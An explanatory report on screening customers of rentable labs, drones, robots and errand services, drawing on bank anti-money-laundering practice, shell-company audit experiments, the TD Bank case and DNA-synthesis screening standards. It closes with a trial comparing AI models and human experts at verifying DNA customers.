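# Customer screening for rentable robots, drones and automated laboratories

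## What is customer screening, and which physical services can strangers rent?

Customer screening is the process of checking who a buyer is, what the buyer wants, and whether filling the order could help someone do harm. Banks screen customers because the law requires it. Many makers of synthetic DNA do it under voluntary standards, and cloud computing companies, which rent out processing power, do some of it to keep fraud and attacks off their machines. Newer businesses face the same problem with physical work. They rent out laboratory robots, drone flights and human errands to customers they never meet, some of whom use software to place their orders.

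A cheap order at an automated laboratory shows where the checks could go. The US biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks opened Ginkgo Cloud Lab on March 2, 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The laboratory sells pictures made of living bacteria at $25 a plate. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* explains how to order through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The customer's software fetches the list of services, then submits an email address, the name of the service and an image of no more than 48 by 32 pixels. It receives a link to an ordinary web checkout. Once the customer has paid, the laboratory grows the picture in fluorescent bacteria on a tray of agar, a jelly used for growing microbes. The customer receives the artwork and a set of time-lapse photographs within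 about a week.

A glowing picture is harmless, but a riskier order would go through the same stages, and the provider could check something at each one. At sign-up, it could check whether the email address belongs to the person who gave it. When the order arrives, it could ask what the finished product can do. At payment, it could check whether the payer is the customer, and at delivery, it could ask who will use the result. As later orders come in, it could look for patterns that no single order shows. Ginkgo's instructions cover the customer's side of the transaction and don't show what the company checks on its own.

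To use a cloud lab, a customer generally has to create a profile with personal details, a commercial or academic affiliation and payment information, according to *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025). The customer then plans the experiment in the provider's software and either sends samples to the lab or uses its stock. Many labs show the data in near-real time, and the customer can often change the instructions while the experiment is under way. A provider that checks only the original order will therefore miss these changes.

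### The four tasks of screening

Know your customer, usually shortened to KYC, is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is, and what risk they pose, before and while serving them. It covers four tasks:

- Identity verification: checking that a customer is the person or organisation they say they are. A reply from the customer's email address is weak evidence. A video call or a government identity document is stronger.
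- Legitimacy verification: checking that a customer has a credible role and a lawful reason for what they order. A scientist might point to publications, a profile on a university's website or a licence to work with a regulated pathogen.
- Order screening: checking the thing ordered instead of the person ordering it. A DNA maker compares the sequence in the order with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens.
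- Monitoring and reporting: watching a customer's dealings after the first sale, and telling the authorities when they look criminal. Banks do this through suspicious activity reports.

These checks are distinct because a customer can pass one and fail another. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal analysis, points out that a malicious actor may work inside a legitimate institution. Their name and post would be real, so only the order or a later pattern of orders could expose them. Order screening can also miss threats. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026), which covers AI tools for designing proteins, argues that content filters will miss novel threats because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. It proposes shifting the emphasis of checks from the content to the customer.

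DNA makers have gone furthest in specifying which checks apply to which customers. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four sets of guidance and found that all of them call for identity verification on every order. All four call for legitimacy verification only when an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning a DNA or RNA sequence that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. For those orders, the provider should also verify the intended use, since a well-qualified biologist may still have no good reason to want a particular toxin gene. The guidance also distinguishes the customer from the end user, the person who uses the product. The paper lists as an open question whether a valid email address is enough to identify someone who orders harmless DNA.

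### What is for rent

A cloud lab is a highly automated laboratory whose experiments customers specify and run remotely through software. Arias and Taylor, who moved part of their research at Carnegie Mellon University to a company called Emerald Cloud Lab, describe the user's experience in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*. The user writes a program in which each command is a laboratory procedure, and the provider's software turns the commands into instructions for instruments and schedules the work. At Emerald, human operators load and run instruments wherever no machine can do the step. Only a handful of firms sell such access to outsiders, some by the single run and others through large yearly contracts. A firm that negotiates a yearly contract has talked with its customer many times before the first experiment.

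The older way to outsource an experiment is to hire a contract research organisation (CRO), a company whose staff carry out the work for customers. A 2019 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that customers have to tell a CRO what experiments they want, while a cloud lab does not necessarily know what its customers are running. A more recent essay by a biosecurity researcher, *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, disputes this, saying that providers ask about a customer's protocol and goals and help to get the protocol working. Both accounts can be right, because holding a protocol is different from understanding it. The provider always has the full list of steps, since a machine cannot carry out a step that nobody has given it, but whether anyone at the company reads the list and understands what the steps are for depends on the company.

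Drone flights are sold as a service in much the same way. Customers of DroneDeploy, a company that sells mapping software, choose where a drone will fly. According to DroneDeploy's *Drone data without ever flying a drone*, the company passes approved missions to a trained and vetted pilot, who flies the drone and uploads the pictures, and the processed data then appear in the customer's account. Only subscribers on the higher-priced plans can use the service. *How To Order a Mission* gives a typical wait of one week in the United States and says staff handle orders during office hours. Aquiline Drones' *Drone-on-demand* advertises to a broader public, offering consumers and businesses a free phone app in which they enter the type of job, an address and a date. The company's staff then evaluate the request and find a nearby operator. With both services, at least one staff member and the pilot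 learn where the drone will fly before the flight.

Companies rent out robots that clean floors, carry goods in warehouses, or walk or roll through a site to inspect it. How much the company knows about a robot's use depends mostly on who operates it. The company's staff see the job if they operate the robot themselves, but if the renter takes it away, the company has only a contract, an address and whatever data the robot records and sends back.

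Errand marketplaces hire out people, and the newest kind takes requests from AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as placing orders and paying, with little or no human direction at each step. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) profiled one such marketplace, RentAHuman, a few weeks after its launch. An agent searches the site's directory of workers by location and price, and the platform holds the payment until the worker sends proof, usually a photograph, that the errand is done.

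### What each provider can see

The table shows what the provider sees in a typical order. The entries for robots apply when the renter operates the machine.

| Service | Person | Payment | Place | Task | Result | Usually out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud lab | Account details, often with an affiliation | Online checkout or contract | Its own premises | Every step, as code | All data from the instruments | The purpose, the end user, and work at other labs |
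| Drone flight | Subscriber or app user | Customer's billing account | Exact site and date | Type of job | The images | Why the customer wants the site, and who receives the images later |
| Robot for hire | Name on the rental contract | Deposit or lease | Delivery address, sometimes the robot's position | Little beyond the stated use | Returned machine and any logs | What the robot did, if it kept no log |
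| Errand marketplace | Account behind the software | Card, platform credit or cryptocurrency | Where the worker goes | Written instructions | Photograph or location record | The principal, and how the errand fits with others |

The last column varies least from row to row. Each of these businesses knows a good deal about the task, or at least the place, but little about the task's purpose. An errand marketplace may also be able to trace an account only as far as a software agent. The order need not identify the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for.

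### The harms, and the safeguards that rental weakens

The most serious worry about laboratories is that a customer could get help with a biological or chemical weapon. Customers could use drones and robots to spy on a home or a guarded site, carry something illegal or cause damage. A worker hired for errands could unknowingly carry out one innocent-looking part of a theft, fraud or harassment campaign.

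Brockmann and colleagues, who work on arms control, judge that a cloud lab could help only with developing and testing an agent. They see producing it in quantity and turning it into a weapon as serious remaining obstacles, and think it highly unlikely that anyone could use a cloud lab for military-scale production without detection. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports progress in laboratory automation but nothing transformative yet. Even so, Brockmann's team warn that the limited screening now in place might not deter a motivated customer who can hide their identity and intentions.

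Before remote rental, a person who wanted to run a dangerous experiment or fly a camera over a site faced practical obstacles that also worked as unplanned customer checks. They had to go in person, where somebody would see them. They also had to get the equipment, and buying it leaves records. Some laboratory equipment is on the export control lists of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants (42 countries and the European Union) coordinate their controls against chemical and biological weapons. The person also had to learn the necessary skills, often over years and among teachers and colleagues who might notice something odd. A remote customer can skip the visit and the purchase.

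Customers need less skill when they rent, but they still need some, though the amount should fall further as the software improves. Arias and Taylor expect that researchers using a mature cloud lab could skip the practice each new technique now requires, but would still need to know what the techniques are for. Brockmann and colleagues add that users still need bench experience to define an experiment well and foresee where it will fail, partly because nobody from the customer's side is in the room to catch mistakes.

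Rental puts a company between the customer and the act, and that company keeps records that no private workshop would. Arias and Taylor note that a cloud lab documents each procedure far more fully than scientists do by hand. People may also look at the work. When OpenAI's model GPT-5 was designing experiments for Ginkgo's machines, it once specified a negative volume of water, which is physically impossible. Scientific American reported that technicians noticed the error and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. But a dangerous instruction may be physically possible, and someone would have to be checking for danger to catch it.

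### Three models and four tests

Nobody has long experience of screening people who rent laboratories or drones by the hour, so proposals borrow from three trades that have dealt with strangers for longer. Most know-your-customer (KYC) practice comes from finance, where the rules are legally binding. Because some customers hide behind companies, banks look for the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls an account. Both Feldman's team and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treat financial rules as a possible model for biology.

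DNA synthesis is the service most similar to a cloud lab. In both, the product can be dangerous and software can read the customer's order, and many cloud lab orders include DNA sequences. The essay on the number of cloud labs proposes that cloud labs adopt DNA makers' safeguards almost unchanged, but screen the experimental protocol as well as the sequence.

Cloud computing is sold in a similar way to these new services. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent computing power, storage and networking, and set them up remotely themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses this analogy to explain cloud labs, where researchers use a central facility as a service without buying or maintaining the equipment. Like the owner of a rented robot, an IaaS company rents out general-purpose machinery and must accept not knowing what most customers do with it.

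Whether any of the three can help here depends on whether it can identify the customer, recognise a dangerous order, reveal the whole job and make providers comply.

A customer check has to identify the end user or principal, not just the account holder. To that end, the DNA guidance that Carter and her co-authors compared calls for third-party vendors to attest that they have verified the people they supply.

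To recognise dangerous orders, a company needs a description of them to check against, and the check must not flag too many harmless orders as suspicious (false positives). DNA makers can start from lists of pathogens. A drone company has much less to check against, because a flight over a roof looks the same whether an insurer or a burglar ordered it.

A split order is a job divided among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. Splitting an order is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes possible networks of automated laboratories that would share out tasks by capability, cost, location and availability. In such a network, every honest experiment might be a split order.

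Compliance depends partly on cost. A provider that screens customers pays for the checks and may lose impatient customers to less careful competitors, so a voluntary standard is weakest where refused customers can go elsewhere. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* names cost as a major barrier to wider screening among DNA makers. Governments could go further and let only licensed customers buy, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that this would severely restrict the market for synthetic DNA.

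## How do banks screen customers, and has it reduced crime?

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to look for people who are hiding criminal profits, paying for terrorism or evading sanctions. The American system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made banks keep records of their customers' dealings and report cash transactions above $10,000 (Judge and Kashyap, *Anti-Money Laundering*, 2024). Congress made money laundering a separate crime in 1986. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, it also made banks find out more about who their customers were, a duty they had long resisted. Nearly every other country now has similar laws, partly because the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, can blacklist countries that fall short.

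### The procedure, step by step

Under FATF's standards, a bank first obtains proof that a corporate customer exists, such as a certificate of incorporation, along with the company's by-laws and registered address. The bank then has to identify the beneficial owner and either see a verified copy of that person's passport or other government photo ID, or meet the person. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021), in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, point out that the bank has to establish both who the person is and whether that person really owns the company. Often an employee or agent applies, so checking only the applicant's passport doesn't tell the bank whose money it is handling.

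The bank also checks the names it has collected against sanctions lists, which are government lists of people and organisations it must not serve. It then rates the customer's risk, using factors such as the company's home country. Under what FATF calls the risk-based approach, riskier customers should face more questions. Findley and his co-authors give the example of someone who walks into a branch with a suitcase of cash. That person has broken no law, but the bank should ask where the money came from and report the visit.

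Screening continues after a customer opens an account. Software searches payments for suspicious patterns, and staff review the alerts. If they cannot find an innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury office that collects these reports for investigators. Businesses filed just over 60,000 of them in 1996 and 3.6 million in 2022. Judge and Kashyap could not tell from the data how much of this growth came from better detection and how much from businesses reporting more to protect themselves. If a bank neglects its duties, its regulator can intervene, and the government can fine or prosecute it.

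A rental company could already copy the early steps. A cloud lab can ask for a passport or the name of a company's owner, and the main sanctions lists are public. The later steps depend on powers that only the state has. Investigators can demand records, and courts can confiscate money. The law also shields banks from liability for the reports they file and keeps those reports confidential. FinCEN can combine reports from thousands of institutions, but if a drone company reports a customer to the police, no similar office combines that report with those from its competitors.

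Government examiners also check that banks screen their customers. Money services businesses, which move or exchange money without being banks, have many of the same legal duties, but the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, supervises them. Judge and Kashyap cite reports that this supervision is far from effective. Banks, which are examined more thoroughly, spend more on compliance and seem to comply better. A rental company that voluntarily adopted the banks' checks might have no examiner at all.

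### Experiments with shell companies

A shell company has no real business but can still own property and hold a bank account. Many have honest uses, but *Global Shell Games* (Sharman 2014) cites a review of 213 large corruption cases, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts. Specialist firms set up and sell these companies, and FATF's standards require the firms to find out who the buyers are.

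The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do. In 2010 and 2011 they posed as 21 consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,800 of these firms around the world. Each email asked for a shell company, and most also asked what identity documents the firm would need. The researchers assigned customer profiles to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the profile. According to Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, the main profiles were a harmless customer and two riskier ones. The harmless customer came from a rich country with little corruption. One of the riskier customers came from a corrupt country and worked in government procurement, and the other came from a country associated with terrorism and said he worked for a charity in Saudi Arabia.

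About six in ten emails got no answer. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 percent that asked for none at all. The customer's risk made little difference. Outside the United States, 8.7 percent of emails from the harmless customer led to an offer that required no documents, compared with 8.9 percent of those from the procurement official and 5.4 percent of those from the terrorism profile. The terrorism figure was lower mainly because more firms ignored the email.

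Firms in tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, more than 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and around 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By then, those rich countries had been pressing tax havens to reform for years. Jurisdictions with stricter laws tended to have stricter firms, but the relationship accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in strictness. Sharman found almost no relationship between firms' behaviour and their country's FATF rating.

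The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, after many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. The table gives the results of both rounds as shares of all emails sent.

| Outcome | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Firm required a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Firm required an identity document, but not a certified one | 10.2% | 9.1% |
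| Firm required no identity document | 8.7% | 10% |

Some firms had closed in the meantime and the second search was more thorough, so the small differences between the columns may mean little. In any case, they show no clear improvement.

Banks face much closer regulation than company-formation firms. The same three researchers tested them in *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), this time using a dozen real companies that they had legally incorporated in countries with different reputations. They sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking to open an account. Some emails demanded secrecy. The stated revenue varied from $500,000 to $30 million, to test whether banks would overlook more for a richer customer.

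According to the 2021 draft of the study, 22.7 percent of the emails got a reply. The researchers had earlier sent the banks a harmless question, and about three quarters had ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with screening. Banks did ignore or refuse the most alarming customers more often, namely companies that demanded secrecy or whose home country suggested a risk of terrorist financing. Revenue made no significant difference. Banks either accepted a risky customer on their usual terms or turned it away, rather than asking for more documents, and this habit can also shut honest people out of accounts.

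In about a third of the replies that requested identification, banks did not specify that it had to be that of the shell company's owner, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), a summary by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. A rental company that accepts orders from assistants, agents or software could easily make the same mistake.

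In the draft, the researchers called banks "remarkably insensitive" to risk. The abstract of the published study, which accompanies its replication data, instead describes banks as moderately responsive, though the effects were small. The researchers suggest that large organisations rely on scripts. A bank writes a standard procedure for opening accounts and its staff apply it to everyone, which leaves little room to judge individual customers. Some of FATF's own officials have said much the same. David Lewis, then its executive secretary, spoke in 2019 of a "100% failure rate" in banks' preventive measures and complained that people were ticking boxes.

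The experiments cover only the first contact, so they cannot show whether monitoring would later have caught a customer who got an account. But an email from a stranger abroad is much closer to how people sign up for remote services than a visit to a bank branch would be.

### The share of criminal money intercepted

Ronald Pol argued in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the system has less than a 0.1 percent impact on criminal finances. According to the rough figures behind this, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), criminals take in an estimated $3 trillion a year and the authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Judge and Kashyap cite two higher official estimates. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime put the share intercepted at 0.2 percent in 2011, and a 2016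 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, put it at 1.1 percent.

All these figures are uncertain, because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. Pol warns in his abstract that the data are poorly validated. His figure for interceptions may also be too low. The IRS's criminal investigators reported $7.7 billion in seizures over three years in cases where the main suspect had a related report under the Bank Secrecy Act, which is about $2.6 billion a year from one agency in one country. Even if the authorities intercepted ten times as much as Pol estimates, 99 percent of the money would still get through.

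A more basic dispute is whether interception is the right thing to measure. Judge and Kashyap point out that if banks deterred criminals completely, there would be little to seize, whereas a poor system could seize large sums because there was so much crime. A low figure could therefore mean success or failure, although they think the present figures are so low that there must be room for improvement.

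Counting seizures also leaves out how investigators use bank records after a crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six agencies about their work from 2015 to 2018. At every agency, most respondents had used Bank Secrecy Act reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72 percent of all respondents had used them in existing ones. The IRS said that more than 83 percent of the criminal investigations it recommended for prosecution over three years had a main suspect with a related report. But businesses file millions of reports a year, and a suspect's appearance in one does not show that it led investigators to the suspect or helped convict them.

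Judge and Kashyap conclude that bank screening deters some crime and makes investigations cheaper and more effective, but falls far short of what it could achieve. The survey supports the claim about investigations fairly well, but the evidence for deterrence is much weaker because none of these figures compares the amount of crime with and without screening. Criminals can also move their money outside the banks, so turning a launderer away may not stop the laundering. It remains unknown whether screening has reduced crime, or by how much.

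### TD Bank

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had a screening programme that looked adequate on paper. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain a programme that met legal requirements. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. It added no monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, while it introduced new payment services. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, some of it with the help of employees.

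The bank's regulators and its own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring. But senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks did. The bank postponed or cancelled improvements. It agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion to settle the criminal case and to accept an independent monitor for three years. The total across all agencies was about $3 billion, and the bank's assets were also capped, according to White & Case's *Lessons Learned from DOJ's First Money Laundering Plea*.

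Prosecutors charged more than two dozen people over the three schemes, so the system eventually caught some of the launderers. By then the bank's failings had lasted almost a decade, despite binding laws and regular examinations.

### The retreat from a US ownership register

Even a diligent bank can struggle to learn who owns a company. In 2016, FATF identified the lack of timely, accurate ownership information as a major gap in the American system. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. In March 2025, an interim rule exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving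 only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the requirement.

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. FinCEN will also delete the information that Americans have already supplied, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Treasury argues that the rule burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that dropping it does not compromise national security.

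Banks must still ask who owns a corporate customer, but in February 2026 FinCEN stopped requiring them to repeat the check each time an existing customer opens another account. They now have to verify the owners once and update the information only when the risk or new facts make it necessary (Troutman, 2026). FinCEN also plans to revise the underlying rule.

It is hard to say how much the federal register would have helped. Findley and Gullo's team note that owners don't have to prove what they declare to the public registers set up elsewhere, and that the British register has included an entry for Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. But without a federal register, a bank has one less record to check against the customer's own account of who owns the company.

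### Carrying the bank model into biology

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman and colleagues describe how the banks' approach could work for biological design tools. Researchers would apply for access through a university, company or other research institution. The institution would confirm each researcher's identity, role and purpose, check them against government exclusion lists, and take responsibility for its decision. The company hosting the tool would choose which institutions to trust and set stricter conditions for more dangerous tools. Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them.

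Once a researcher had access, software would compare each design with known pathogens and look for hazardous functions. A person would review any match that did not fit the researcher's stated purpose. Someone working on an influenza vaccine could have a good reason to produce a sequence resembling a viral protein, but someone signed up to study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, would have to explain it. The host would also watch for warning signs that build up over months, such as repeated matches or unusual patterns of access, and a person would decide whether to suspend the account.

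The host could cut off a researcher who broke the rules, or a whole institution that kept vouching for rule-breakers. Hosts would share lists of those they had excluded, much as banks may share information about suspects. Feldman and colleagues say hosts could start immediately by changing their terms of service, without a new law.

The proposal calls the financial system a "proven model", which claims more than the record supports. Banks do combine identity checks with monitoring, and investigators do use the results, but nobody has shown that this prevents much crime. In the experiments, banks were also weakest at varying their checks according to risk, which the proposal relies on. A university office that handles hundreds of access requests could end up treating them all alike, as banks do. The host could guard against this by fixing the extra checks for each dangerous tool in advance,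 so that they don't depend on anyone's judgement of the applicant.

Universities should do better than banks in one respect, because they have interviewed their researchers, hired them and worked alongside them, whereas the banks in the experiment knew their customers only from an email. The shell-company results therefore have little bearing on a professor at a well-known university, and are more relevant to an unfamiliar institute that vouches for its own staff. Feldman and colleagues accept that a hostile state could set up a front institution, but they are somewhat reassured because, they say, finance has ways to detect people who hide behind complex ownership. Such methods exist, but many of the firms and banks in the experiments did not ask for the owner's documents, and the United States has now abandoned its register of domestic companies' owners.

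Voluntary adoption would let the scheme start quickly, but it would leave out government supervision, which seems to matter a great deal. Zimmerman, summarizing the first shell-company experiment, reports that compliance is highest where governments regulate and audit the firms. Feldman and colleagues expect hosts to act because a public scandal would hurt them, and think shared exclusion lists could stop banned users from moving to a competitor. But TD Bank's executives had both the bank's reputation and the law to consider, and they still let its monitoring deteriorate.

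The financial record better supports the proposal's other aim, making users traceable. If investigators found a dangerous design, they could link it to a verified person and to the institution that vouched for them. Feldman and colleagues expect this to deter people acting alone more than states, which seems reasonable, though it won't deter someone who doesn't mind being caught. Timing is a bigger difference between the two fields. Launderers usually have to keep moving money, so a bank that misses the first payment may notice a later one, and tracing the money afterwards can recover some of the loss. Someone planning a biological attack might need only a few designs, and investigators might not look at the records until people were ill.

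Cloud labs could adopt institutional vouching more easily than other rental services, because many of their customers have an employer that could vouch for them. Vouching would work less well for drones, robots and errands, since a homeowner who wants pictures of a damaged roof, for example, has no institution to ask.

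## How do DNA makers screen customers, and how well does it work?

Companies that make synthetic DNA never meet most of their customers. A scientist designs a sequence on a computer, orders it online and receives the molecule in a parcel. Most customers want DNA for ordinary work such as vaccine research or diagnostic tests, and some of that work needs sequences from dangerous pathogens. A small minority of orders could do great harm in the wrong hands. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without using a sample of the virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how American policy developed from there.

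A DNA maker knows more about an order than a bank knows about a payment. The order reveals both what the customer wants and who the customer is, as IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out. The maker can also wait to ship the DNA until the customer has answered its questions.

The industry began screening before any government asked it to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech tried out software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens regulated in the United States, and its staff followed up the matches. But in 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a short piece of smallpox virus DNA and found that many suppliers did not always screen their orders. Three years later, two of the largest manufacturers proposed replacing human review with a faster, cheaper automatic check. Critics said this would work less well than many firms' existing screening, and the manufacturers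 withdrew the idea within months. Both then helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen sequences and customers.

Human review is still the expensive part of screening. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a British estimate that investigating the customer behind a flagged order costs £73, while checking the sequence costs £0.53.

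### Basic checks and fuller checks

Carter and colleagues show how the extra checks for sequences of concern work in practice, using forms written by IBBIS, a non-profit in Geneva that supports DNA screening.

A new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, delivery address, institution and website, and states whether they will use the DNA themselves. The company looks for the name on government watchlists, confirms that the email address works and matches the institution, and finds the delivery address on a map. Most customers go through no other checks.

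A customer who orders a sequence of concern has to fill in a longer form. The company confirms their identity more thoroughly, through a call, a commercial identity service or a government document. The customer also supplies evidence of a credible role, such as publications or a grant. Staff check that the evidence is recent, agrees with the rest of the form and fits the sequence in the order.

The customer then describes the planned use. A biosafety officer, or someone else who oversees biological risk at the institution, can sign the form to show that the institution has approved the work, so the company doesn't have to judge the project itself. If nobody can sign, or the company doesn't know the institution, IBBIS recommends that the company look for at least two other signs that the institution is genuine, such as its registration as a legal entity or its safety training.

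The banks in the shell-company experiments rarely adjusted their questions to the risk. DNA makers have less need for staff to spot risky customers, because software checks the ordered sequence and a flagged order triggers extra questions. But if the software misses a dangerous sequence, the buyer may have to prove little more than that an email address works.

Epstein and his co-authors describe an October 2025 study in which a team that included Microsoft and two DNA makers showed that some screening tools failed to recognise potentially dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The team also helped to develop a software patch, and in a second attempt the patched software flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders.

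### Four sets of guidance

The IBBIS forms follow four sets of guidance from 2024. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued one, which a new American policy has since replaced, and the British government issued another. The other two are the IGSC's protocol for its members and an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard that covers only double-stranded DNA. The table, drawn from the comparison by Carter's team, shows some points on which the four agree or differ. "Partly" means the guidance implies a practice or includes some of it, and "no" means it doesn't explicitly mention the practice.

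| Practice | US framework | UK guidance | IGSC protocol | ISO standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All orders** | | | | |
| Verify the customer's identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do further checks, such as sanctions lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Check that the delivery address makes sense | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| **Sequences of concern** | | | | |
| See government-issued identification | No | Yes | Yes | No |
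| Check the customer's institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check government permits | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Ask about a biosafety officer or other oversight | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ask for a written description of the use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Be stricter if no institution oversees the work | Partly | Partly | No | No |

All four documents agree on what a company should find out, but they agree much less on what evidence it should ask for. A company could follow the ISO standard without asking for a passport or a permit, while the British guidance calls for both. None of the four fully covers the delivery address, although it determines who receives the product.

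### What counts as proof

Even a company that wants to follow the guidance has to make many decisions for itself. Carter and her co-authors list some open questions, such as whether it is ever right to ship DNA to a home address and how a new company can show that it needs a sequence of concern.

Simple checks can also be inconclusive. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and few publish one that a supplier could easily find and use. Different people share names, and names from non-Latin scripts are harder to match. An email address is a poor guide too, since some scientists at well-established universities use personal accounts.

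The customer's stated purpose is often the weakest evidence. DNA makers told IBBIS that many customers write only "research purposes". The phrase fits almost every honest order, and a dishonest customer could easily write it too, so it doesn't help the company tell them apart. A longer answer helps only if someone can judge it. At an IBBIS workshop, a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to assess sequences from several pathogens and left with more sympathy for the people who do this work. An expert on one pathogen may know little about the risks or legitimate uses of another.

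Asking for a biosafety officer's signature leaves the judgement to someone closer to the work, but companies can't always reach the right person while an impatient customer waits. The approval may also leave out some of the people on a project or some of the sequences they will need. IBBIS once planned to ask every established institution for a signature, but changed the form after learning that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process.

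Companies also have a commercial reason not to question customers too closely. Some that tried early versions of the forms worried that customers would take offence at having to prove their "legitimacy". The concern is understandable, since nearly everyone they question will be honest.

### A trial of AI assistance

Much of the work is searching public records, which AI models can do cheaply. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* compared human experts with five models released before November 2025. Three came from American companies (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok 4) and two from Chinese ones (MiniMax M2 and GLM 4.6). The researchers, some of whom build or study screening tools, ran each model once with web search alone and once with web search plus a US sanctions database, a scientific literature index and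 a register of researchers.

The models had five tasks:

- confirm that the customer works at the institution they name
- confirm that the institution does life sciences research
- check that the customer's email domain belongs to it
- look for the customer and the institution on sanctions lists
- find earlier work by either that relates to the order

For each of the first four tasks, the model had to raise a flag, clear the customer or say that the evidence was insufficient. For the fifth, it only had to list relevant work.

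The researchers built 41 customer profiles from real scientists and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Twenty-seven of the scientists, or their companies, had a record of work on such sequences. Seven had worked only on harmless sequences, so a careful screener should have noticed the mismatch. The other seven worked at universities on the US government's consolidated list of restricted parties.

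The human experts were two of the paper's authors. Each screened about half of the profiles, with roughly 30 minutes per profile. The table compares them with the best set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro with the added databases. The set-up's cost and time include a person's review of the model's report.

| Measure | Best AI set-up | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on flags | 90.2% | 89.0% |
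| All measures combined, including the quality of sources | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The difference in flag accuracy is far too small to show which was better. It amounts to about two of 164 decisions (four on each of 41 profiles), and the trial could reliably detect only gaps of 10 to 14 percentage points. The cost saving is much clearer. Most of the remaining $1.18 pays for the human reviewer, and Gemini's own searches cost about 10 cents.

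Access to good records mattered more than the choice of model. Of the ten set-ups, Gemini with the extra databases ranked first and Gemini without them ranked last. The databases helped most with checking for sanctions, because ordinary web searches rarely find the official lists. But models with the databases searched the web less, so they missed patents and news stories about people working in industry.

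The researchers also examined 126 wrong decisions by the models and the human experts. About 40 percent, the largest group, came from misapplying the criteria, such as not flagging a personal email address because its owner was a reputable scientist. Clearer instructions could prevent many of these. In another quarter, the screener didn't find information that others had found.

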